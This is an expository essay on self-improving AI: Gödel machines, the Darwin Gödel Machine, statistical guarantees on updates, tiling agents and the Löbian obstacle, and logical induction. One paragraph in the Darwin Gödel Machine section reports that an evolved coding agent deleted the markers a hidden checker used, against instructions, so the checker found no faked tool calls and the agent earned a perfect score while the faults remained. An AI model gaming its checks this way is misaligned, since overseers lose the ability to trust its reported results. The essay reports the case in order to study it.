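Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". For example, suppose a machine with no limit on its lifetime evaluates a rewrite that doubles the solver's speed but also opens the valve if the program searching for contradictions in A ever finds one. In the machine's utility function, the penalty for opening the valve outweighs any gain in speed. If A is consistent, the valve stays shut and the rewrite is an improvement. But A cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot rule out the penalty and leaves its code unchanged.

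Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because he thinks humans can't do much either when a rewrite can't be proved useful. But that is true only of rewrites that can't be proved useful in any system people have reason to accept. Anyone who accepts Con(A) can easily prove that the rewrite in the example is useful. People can also adopt a change because it did well in tests. The machine can modify its axioms, but Schmidhuber's example is adding theorems that already follow from them, which shortens later proofs without making anything new provable. Con(A), the first step in Turing's progression, does not follow from the axioms, so the machine can't add it this way.

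### Attempts to build one

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber describes an environment where pressing a lever always earns the maximum reward, and a short proof shows that the machine should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing. The proof only has to show which option is better, without calculating the value of either.

Realistic changes to an AI system are much harder to assess. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on the model's training and the tasks. Proving that it helps would require axioms describing how the model behaves on those tasks. The paper calls such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin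 and colleagues, 2025) is more precise, noting that formal reasoning can handle uncertainty and that the difficulty is obtaining a suitable model and a proof for a complex learning system.

Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation of the Gödel machine existed yet. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, later worked on one, and the two published *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). Steunebrink described a programming system called Sleight in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). Sleight lets running code inspect and modify itself safely, and on an ordinary desktop computer it gave the code about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. He considered that technical problem solved, but he was still working on a description of the system's behaviour that the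 system could reason about. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that included the prover itself. He did not report that the machine had found a proof that any rewrite would be useful.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody could build a feasible Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived. But the best-known of those agents dropped the requirement of proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps that requirement and claims that its "introspective self-improvement program" is equivalent to a Gödel machine. Somebody still has to supply the axioms and the utility function from outside, so the practical obstacle remains.

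### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replace proof with tests on coding problems. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent then takes the tests.

The system archives every agent that runs and can still edit code. In each round it picks an agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A change can therefore survive even if it makes the agent worse. In one experiment, scores fell twice before rising again along the line of agents that led to the best one.

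Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in existing Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models did not change, so the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as editing individual lines or making several attempts and choosing the best. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19.0% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

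Two comparison systems did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. The other had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a bad change made later improvements harder. These results support the view that the agents became better at improving agents, at least when the improvement is itself a coding task. Zhang and colleagues assume that coding scores measure this ability. They also kept the procedure for choosing and storing agents fixed, so the system could modify less of itself than Schmidhuber's design could.

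In a separate experiment, the system gamed the measure used to score it. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result when no tool had run, and Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this. The agents' code added special markers to the record whenever a real tool ran, and a hidden checking program looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate a fake. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker found no fakes even though the problem remained. Another agent scored 1.67 with genuine improvements. Agents gamed the measure more often when they could see the checking code.

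Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because the checker's score didn't capture what the researchers wanted. If the utility function were that score, a Gödel machine could prove that removing the markers raises its utility, and would then remove them.

Later designs take the same approach. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces modifications.

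### Statistical guarantees in place of proof

Test scores are noisy, so choosing the highest of many tends to exaggerate progress. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Two recent methods limit how often a system adopts changes that only appear to help.

Wu and colleagues define a false commitment as adopting an update whose true average score is no higher than that of the version it replaces. Before the kth test, their method sets a permitted error probability α_k. The sum of these probabilities must not exceed a chosen limit δ; for example, α_k = δ/(k(k+1)) meets this condition. If the error probability of each test is at most α_k regardless of earlier results, the probability of even one false commitment in an unlimited series of attempts is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, there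 is at least a 95% chance that every adopted update raises the true average score.

One suitable test works like a bet on the new version. It starts with a stake of 1 and, for each fresh task, multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the new version's score minus the old one's and λ is a fraction chosen beforehand. The system adopts the update only if the stake reaches 1/α. If the new version is no better on average, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the probability of ever reaching that threshold is at most α.

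The guarantee does not mean that the system will find any improvements, since a system that rejects every change also satisfies it. It holds only if the measure and the distribution of tasks stay the same and updates cannot alter the evaluator or its records. The marker experiment broke this last condition because the agents could edit code that the checker relied on.

Small gains take many comparisons to confirm. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that is sufficient for one simple test. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 9,500 paired comparisons for a 90% chance of detecting a true gain of five percentage points on the first attempt, and about 236,000 for a gain of one point. Other tests may need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated even its most promising SWE-bench agents on only 200 problems. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a rule that skipped confirmation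 and relied on eight sample comparisons made at least one false commitment in 76.5% of runs.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) accepts a weaker guarantee so that more useful updates can be adopted. Under the paper's method, TRUST, an update is unacceptable if it lowers the true average score by at least a chosen amount ε. Over a fixed number of rounds, the expected share of unacceptable updates among those adopted is at most a chosen limit q. This limit applies to the average over possible runs, so a single run can exceed it. Losses smaller than ε don't count, but they can accumulate. If ε is one percentage point, twenty acceptable updates could together lower the score by almost twenty points. The paper derives a separate lower bound on the final gain.

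TRUST also reuses test tasks, and an agent that has learned from earlier results may do better on those tasks than on new ones. The proof assumes this advantage stays within a limit set by the designers. In experiments on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, an average of 45.59% of adopted updates were not real improvements when the rule was to accept any higher score, compared with 2.78% under TRUST.

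### A proposal for systems that extend themselves

The statistical methods let a system adopt changes it can't prove useful, but people still choose the measure of success. In the preprint *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (October 2026), Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues object to fixing either the goals or the axioms. They criticise the Gödel machine for accepting only what follows from its initial axioms, and propose a system that responds to undecidable questions by building a stronger successor.

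Hegelich and colleagues require a successor system to preserve the earlier system's valid reasoning in translation and to settle at least one question the earlier system could not decide. These conditions are too weak to exclude bad extensions. Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" keeps every proof in PA and settles a question PA leaves open, but gives the wrong answer. Hegelich and colleagues accept that several extensions can meet both conditions and that a new one may introduce inconsistencies. They rely on a higher level of the system to select among the extensions, which leaves unsolved the problem Turing found in choosing notations.

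The preprint uses Gödel's theorems as a guide to design and says that they need not apply strictly. It nevertheless infers from them that every intelligent system has a permanent "frontier of ambiguity". The theorems don't establish this claim, so it is an assumption of the proposal. An undecidable sentence in a formal system is different from an ambiguous observation or an unclear goal.

The mathematical result announced in the preprint concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. According to this result, a system with a fixed description, fixed rules of change and a fixed starting state cannot generate a history containing irreducible new information. For a deterministic system without outside input, this is because a short program can reproduce the first n steps from the rules, the starting state and the number n. Input from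 the world can supply new information, but so can coin tosses, and the result gives no way to tell which additions would make the system's reasoning more reliable.

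## Tiling agents: trusting a successor that reasons in the same system

Before a Gödel machine rewrites its proof searcher, it has to show that the new searcher will lead to good actions, even though the proofs it will find are not yet known. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty on its own in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), an early draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that follows the same rule.

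An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design are willing to build more of the same, much as copies of one tile cover a floor. No consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. A parent that relies on such a proof therefore cannot approve a successor that uses the same axioms and rules, even though it seems to have as much reason to trust the successor as to trust itself.

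Proof is desirable here because small risks add up over a long chain of successors. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, a million rewrites would have about a 63% chance of corrupting them.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose the parent and the successor both use the formal system T, and both control a valve that must stay shut. Safe(b) is the never-statement "taking action b never leads to the valve opening". Each agent takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of Safe(b), and otherwise does nothing, which is harmless. (In the 2013 draft, the agent instead has to prove that an action either achieves a goal or changes nothing important.) Building the successor is itself an action, and its consequences include everything the successor later does.

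The parent can read the successor's code and prove in T that the successor follows the rule, but it can't predict which actions the successor will take. If it could, the successor would be no better at finding proofs than the parent, so there would be little point in building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a more capable successor in general terms, without working out its individual decisions.

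### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for every sentence φ,

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means that φ is true if T proves it. Anyone who considers T sound believes this for every φ, but by Löb's theorem, T proves it only for sentences that it proves anyway. The derivation uses three facts about any T with enough arithmetic:

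- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because it can check the proof.
- T proves that □φ and □(φ → ψ) together imply □ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside T.

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The construction that gave Gödel his sentence G also gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). T then proves each of the following lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), from the equivalence for L.
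2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □φ, from line 3 and the third fact.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.
6. L, from line 5 and the equivalence for L.
7. □L, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1.

### The Löbian obstacle

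To build the successor, the parent has to prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe. The natural argument has four lines:

1. The successor takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of Safe(b).
2. So if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b).
3. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).

The successor's code establishes line 1, and line 2 restates it. The problem is line 3, which the parent needs for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 only for actions that T already proves safe. If the parent knows only the rule that governs the successor's choices, the argument therefore requires T to prove every action safe, including "open the valve now". A consistent T cannot prove that action safe if it can prove it unsafe. The wiki page *tiling agents* calls the inability to establish this kind of trust the Löbian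 obstacle.

The obstacle affects only proofs that the parent hasn't seen. If the successor hands over a finished proof of Safe(b), the parent can check it and reach the same conclusion without line 3. The parent can also approve a successor that works through a fixed list of ten actions if the parent has already proved each one safe, but then the parent has done all the difficult work itself.

Loosening the rule so that a proof of a proof also counts would permit every action, even though any chain of such proofs seems bound to end in a proof of safety. Suppose an agent may take an action b if b is acceptable, and "b is acceptable" means that either b is safe or T proves that b is acceptable. By this definition, if T proves b acceptable, then b is acceptable. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves every action acceptable, and the agent may open the valve at once.

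### Trust that runs out

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. In Turing's sequence of systems, T(n) has the consistency of T(n−1) as an axiom. If a consistent system proves a never-statement, that statement is true. T(n) can prove that this holds for T(n−1), so it proves line 3 for every proof of safety in T(n−1). An agent that uses T(n) can therefore approve a successor that uses T(n−1).

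For example, an agent that uses T(3) can approve one that uses T(2), which can approve one that uses T(1), and so on down to T(0). The agent that uses T(0) can still act on its own proofs, but it can't approve another successor of this kind. A chain that starts with T(n) can therefore have only n generations of approved successors.

Starting with the infinite system T(ω) doesn't remove the limit. T(ω) proves that T(k) is consistent for every number k, so an agent using T(ω) can choose a successor that uses T(k) for any k. But the agent has to choose a specific k, and the chain of trusted successors then ends after k more generations. Starting with a larger ordinal has the same problem because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

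The limit may matter less in practice, because a short program can list the first billion consistency axioms and a system might never need a billion successors. The designers must still accept all those axioms at the start, and each successor can prove slightly less than its parent. Trust also works in only one direction, so two agents that use the same system can't delegate tasks to each other based on future proofs.

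### Sequences without a last generation

To avoid a last generation, one could use an endless sequence of systems S(0), S(1), S(2), …, where an agent using one system can trust a successor using the next. Each S(n) contains T and, for every sentence φ, an axiom stating that if S(n+1) proves φ, then φ. The systems are all formally equal in strength, so successors don't get weaker.

The systems S(n) are all inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "every S(n) is inconsistent", and suppose T proves E. Every S(n) contains T, so S(n) proves that S(n+1) proves 0 = 1. But S(n) trusts S(n+1), so S(n) also proves 0 = 1. This holds for every n, so E is true. T can carry out this argument, so T proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, T proves E. If T is sound, every system in the sequence is therefore inconsistent.

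Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair adds a condition to each trust axiom. With Peano arithmetic (PA) as T, S(n) trusts S(n+1) only if n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in the set theory ZF. If ZF is consistent, PA can check the condition by calculation for any particular n, so each system can still trust the next. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because this would amount to proving ZF consistent. The argument that showed the simpler sequence to be inconsistent needs all the conditions together, so it fails here. A contradiction in S(0) would allow a system only slightly stronger than PA to prove ZF consistent, which that system can't do.

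But the same argument now shows that every S(n) proves that one of the conditions fails, and hence that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that uses S(0) concludes that the contradiction-search program for ZF will eventually open the valve. Since S(0) is consistent, any never-statement it proves is true, so an agent that only has to keep the valve shut can rely on its safety proofs. But an agent that has to open the valve to relieve boiler pressure could connect it to the program and consider the job done, even though the valve would stay shut forever.

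Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe a related failure, the procrastination paradox. An agent must ensure that a button gets pressed, and it may leave this to a successor if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. If the agent fully trusts its successor's proofs, it can reason that the successor will also act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody presses the button. Removing the Löbian obstacle is therefore dangerous if the new system trusts itself too freely.

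### A parameter that counts down

Fallenstein also found a way to use one system for every generation. The system, here called P, extends PA with a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. For each formula φ, P has an axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1). An agent reasoning in P can therefore trust proofs in P, but with κ reduced by one.

Agents that use P take an action only after proving that it keeps the valve shut for the next κ steps. Suppose the parent wants to build a successor with the same rule, and building it takes one harmless step. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the successor acts only on proofs in P that its actions are safe for κ steps. From this, the parent can conclude that those actions are safe for κ−1 steps. Adding the building step gives κ steps, so the parent can approve the successor.

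Induction on κ shows that P is consistent. When κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If everything P proves is true when κ is n, then the new axioms are also true when κ is n+1, because they only apply P's conclusions to n. P's theorems are therefore true for every value of κ. People who follow this argument know that an action approved in P is safe for any number of steps, since they can choose κ as large as they like. The agents can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, so the guarantee of permanent safety comes from reasoning outside P. It's also unclear what an agent should take κ to represent when it makes a decision.

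### Separating suggestions from checking

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares discuss agents with two parts. A suggester of any complexity proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action is safe. A small verifier then checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the agent takes the action; otherwise, it does something harmless.

This makes many improvements easy to approve. The parent can replace the suggester with a much better one without understanding how it works, because the verifier will reject a bad proof. But the parent still has to prove that any action the verifier accepts is safe, and if the verifier uses the parent's own system, this is line 3 again. The design also needs one of the other repairs, or designers who vouch for the verifier themselves and never let the agent replace it.

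Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of line 3 in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL), to build a mathematical model of HOL inside HOL itself. For a given statement φ, their method produces a machine-checked theorem that if HOL proves φ, then φ is true. This requires the extra assumption that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that HOL can't prove it exists. The theorem covers proofs that don't use this assumption, so it is consistent with Löb's theorem, just as T(1) can prove the same kind of theorem about T(0).

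Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, a relative of the κ method intended for verifying systems that replace themselves, by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Their work shows that an existing proof assistant can mechanically produce the kind of trust statement a parent needs. As in the theory, someone still has to accept assumptions stronger than the system whose proofs they want to trust.

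### Is a proof of soundness necessary?

In an online exchange about the Löbian obstacle, one participant argued that it results from a bad definition of trust. An agent that acts on its proofs already treats them as reliable without having proved that they are, just as a chess program chooses moves without proving that it has the correct rules. If the successor's proofs use the same system, the parent can believe their conclusions as it believes its own. The participant also argued that any definition under which an agent fails to trust itself must be wrong, because an agent that constantly doubted its own reasoning would waste its time.

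The other participant agreed that a parent can accept a finished proof, but pointed out that it has to decide whether to build the successor before any such proof exists. If the parent acts only on proofs in T, its informal confidence in T can't affect this decision, so it still refuses. If its confidence does affect the decision, the parent is really reasoning in a larger system than T, and the same question arises for successors that use the larger system. The parent could approve a successor restricted to T, but this successor would be weaker, as in the descending chain. Trust here means being willing to hand over an important task, and an agent that won't hand one to its own future self is badly designed.

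I can't rebut this reply for agents that must prove safety in T before they act, but their designers can change that rule.

The designers could allow an agent to build any successor that provably follows the same rule. The parent would then need only line 1, and the designers would judge for themselves whether T is sound. But a successor with a different, equally good rule would not qualify.

### Proving that proofs will exist

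Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, builds a similar permission into the definition of a good successor. In his toy problem, a program must accept chocolate whenever someone offers it and decide which programs to accept as successors. Every program in any chain of successors must also accept the chocolate.

The program can't prove itself good under the obvious approach, which is to call a program good if every chain of successors starting from it always accepts the chocolate, and to accept only successors that T proves good. It would have to prove that every program T proves good really is good. Applying this to a program that refuses chocolate would give a proof in T that T is consistent.

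Under Payor's new definition, a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good in the same sense. The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so the construction behind Gödel's sentence makes it legitimate. Suppose a program accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor exactly when T proves the successor good. This program is good provided that if T proves a successor good, then T proves it good. That is trivially true, so the program can accept a copy of itself.

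People still have to assume that T is sound to conclude that the whole chain accepts the chocolate. The first program is good, so T proves that the second is good. If T is sound, the second really is good, and the same argument applies to each later program. The program never makes this inference itself. Payor acknowledges that the idea is about 13 years old and that the solution is brittle. For example, his program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, although anyone who considers T sound would accept it.

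### Tiling without proofs

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so simpler results may be possible. In their framework, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if the agent trusts its own later decisions in this sense.

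The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. UDT recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. Such agents should have less reason to rewrite their own code to commit themselves to future choices.

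Demski and colleagues prove three theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. The first concerns an agent using UDT 1.1, which starts by choosing a policy that covers every possible observation. The theorem assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on the code that produces it. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same expected utility as one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because a single calculation settles every response in advance, the agent never has to trust a decision it can't predict.

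UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it chooses red, even though choosing green twice would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem rules this out by assuming that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good when the agent evaluates one action at a time. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

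The third theorem also concerns UDT 1.0 and makes five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not another self-modification.
- A self-modification has the same expected utility as pretending to make it when the agent would give the new response anyway.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later response to its own maximising procedure as by working out the best pair of responses now.
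- The agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it will choose whichever action maximises expected utility, without necessarily knowing which action this is.

Under these assumptions, forcing a particular later response is never better than leaving the choice until later, so the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modification. The result largely satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent needn't know what it will do later. But the third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The agent also has to calculate expectations about its own expectations, which raises problems of self-reference that the theorem doesn't resolve.

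All three theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification. An indifferent agent could still remove a safeguard. The theorems also apply regardless of what the utility function rewards, so a badly chosen goal can persist as reliably as a good one.

The follow-up manuscript *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the third assumption. If that assumption fails by at most ε and the others hold exactly, the agent values a self-modification at most ε above the best alternative. The manuscript claims that the average error of an agent that learns from repeated decisions tends to zero. Errors could still continue forever if they became rare enough. An agent that misjudged a self-modification at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 1,000 errors in the first million rounds, and its average error would still tend to zero. One irreversible modification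 in any of those rounds could do permanent damage.

The manuscript's result also depends on conditions on how the agent's decisions affect one another. One version instead requires the agent to explore its environment, which is unsuitable for an agent that must never open the valve.

UDT also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities the agent starts with. In his essay *coherent care*, Demski counts this as a drawback of the theory because it is unclear what the prior should contain, including which mathematical truths the agent should already know. An agent with limited computing time can't start with all of them.

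Demski has since made refining decision theory a lower priority. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, which are procedures that assign probabilities to statements they have not yet proved. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI, and the aim is to work out when the first should trust the second.

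## Logical induction: assigning probabilities to unproved statements

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction, which Demski's model uses, as one way to go beyond agents that act only on proofs. A logical inductor uses a fixed algorithm to revise its probabilities as new theorems are proved.

### Tarski's theorem and a way round it

To state "everything I conclude is true", an agent needs a formula that expresses truth in its own language. Tarski proved in 1933 that the language of arithmetic has no such formula. Suppose it had a formula True such that φ ↔ True(code of φ) held for every sentence φ. The construction behind Gödel's G would then give a sentence L for which L ↔ not-True(code of L), so L would be true if and only if it was not true. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but the same argument shows that it can't define truth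 for itself.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced their work in a short post, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They add a symbol P to the language, where P(φ) stands for the probability that the reasoner assigns to φ. The probabilities obey the usual laws, and every theorem has probability 1. They also satisfy a reflection principle for all rational numbers a and b:

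if a < P(φ) < b, then the sentence "a < P(φ) < b" has probability 1.

Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) < 0.5". If P(L) were below 0.5, the principle would give "P(L) < 0.5", and therefore L, probability 1. If P(L) were above 0.5, the principle would give "P(L) > 0.5" probability 1, and therefore L probability 0. Both results contradict their assumptions, so P(L) must be exactly 0.5, which is consistent with the principle. The reasoner assigns probability 1 to P(L) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 0.5 to P(L) lying below 0.5. It can describe its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly.

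A fixed-point theorem shows that such probabilities exist but not how to calculate them, and no program can calculate every P(φ), even to within 0.1. Suppose one could. It could then sort all sentences into a high box and a low box, with every theorem of PA in the high box and every sentence that PA refutes in the low box. Let D be the sentence "the program puts D in the low box". If the program puts D in the low box, writing out the computation gives a proof of D in PA, so D belongs in the high box. If the program puts D in the high box, PA refutes D, so D belongs in the low box.

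This argument rules out every computable assignment that gives theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) makes the same point about "logically omniscient" probabilities, which respect all logical consequences at once. It mentions defining probabilities over "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that may contradict each other. Logical induction is similar because it allows for possibilities that nobody has yet refuted.

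### Prices in place of proofs

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require it to be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. But 10% would be a more sensible probability for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a partial solution based on a market. A "deductive process" releases the theorems of a formal system T day by day. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, an algorithm also sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 represents a probability of 30%.

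A trader is a program that produces a plan for buying and selling shares each day. Its running time on day n must stay within some polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. The plan can depend on the current prices, but only continuously. For example, a trader may gradually buy fewer shares as the price rises from 50 to 60 cents, but it may not switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day in every "plausible world", meaning any assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and plausible worlds, its losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader of this kind exploits.

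For the contradiction-search program for ZF, let S(n) be the sentence "the valve is shut after 2^n steps". If ZF is consistent, PA can prove each S(n) by writing out the computation. Suppose the market prices S(n) at 30 cents on day n, for every n. A trader buys one share of the current day's sentence, waits until the deductive process releases a proof, then buys a share of that day's sentence. Each round earns 70 cents, so 1,000 rounds earn $700. The trader holds only one unresolved share at a time, so it never risks more than 30 cents. It exploits the market, so these prices don't form a logical inductor.

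Suppose another trader buys a share every day without waiting for earlier shares to resolve, and the proof of S(n) arrives on about day 2^n. By day 1,000 this trader has about 990 unresolved shares, which cost almost $300. In some plausible world, all of them are worthless. The possible loss keeps growing, so this trader doesn't exploit the market under the criterion, even though every share eventually pays.

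A trader can also profit from sentences that T never settles. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and once the process releases "φ or ψ", they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why shares need to be valued this way. If shares paid only when somebody proved the sentence, prices would measure provability, and shares in Con(PA) and in its negation would both be worthless, although one of the two is true.

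### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process, and they construct one in four steps:

1. List all the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that doesn't produce a valid plan in time makes no trade that day.
2. For each trader and each whole-dollar budget b, make a copy that scales down its trades so that it can't lose more than b in any plausible world.
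3. Combine the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b).
4. On day n, choose prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The weights keep the combined trader's total loss to at most $2. If any trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and so would the combined trader. But step 4 limits the combined trader's total gain to less than $1, so no trader exploits the market.

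The combined trader's plan depends on the prices that step 4 has to choose. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a rule that adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Because the plan is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys shares in a sentence only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it can't gain in any world. Only finitely many sentences matter on a given day, so a program can search through rational prices until it finds a set close enough to the fixed point. The 2013 proof needed a fixed point for all sentences at once, which no program can approximate in this way.

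### What the criterion guarantees

The proofs of the main theorems all show that if the prices lacked a certain property, some trader could exploit them. For example, suppose the price of φ fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, earning at least 20 cents each time. The price of every sentence therefore converges to a limit. If T is consistent, the limit is 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that T refutes. For sentences that T doesn't settle, it lies strictly between 0 and 1.

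The 30-cent example illustrates a stronger theorem, called provability induction. If a program can generate a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For the valve, the price of S(n) on day n approaches 1, although the proof may not arrive until day 2^n. A similar result holds for statements that look random. If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 for those digits that the deductive process has not yet calculated.

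Provability induction also applies to consistency. "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with m or fewer symbols" is a finite claim, and a consistent T can prove it by checking every string up to that length. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The probability the inductor assigns on day n to this claim with m = f(n) approaches 1 as n grows. A logical inductor over PA gives the same result even for the stronger system ZFC, if ZFC is consistent.

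But the probability of Con(T) itself doesn't approach 1 if T leaves Con(T) undecided. The deductive process never releases theorems that rule out the non-standard models in which T is "inconsistent", so the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. The same is true of "the valve never opens" for T's own contradiction-search program, even as claims about longer and longer finite runs become almost certain.

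In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that would avoid this. It requires confidence in a general statement to approach certainty as confirmed instances accumulate. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both meet this condition and have coherent limiting probabilities.

Tarski's theorem shows why, if the condition applies to general statements of any complexity. Simple facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 are theorems, so their limiting price is 1. A true "there is an x" statement follows from one true instance, so it has limiting price 1 if that instance does. Gaifman's condition would give a true "for every x" statement limiting price 1 once all its instances had that price. Repeating these steps for more complex statements would give every truth of arithmetic limiting price 1 and every falsehood 0. Because a program calculates the daily prices, "the limiting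 price of φ is 1" can be written as a formula of arithmetic. That formula would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski showed no formula of arithmetic can do.

### Prices for sentences about the prices

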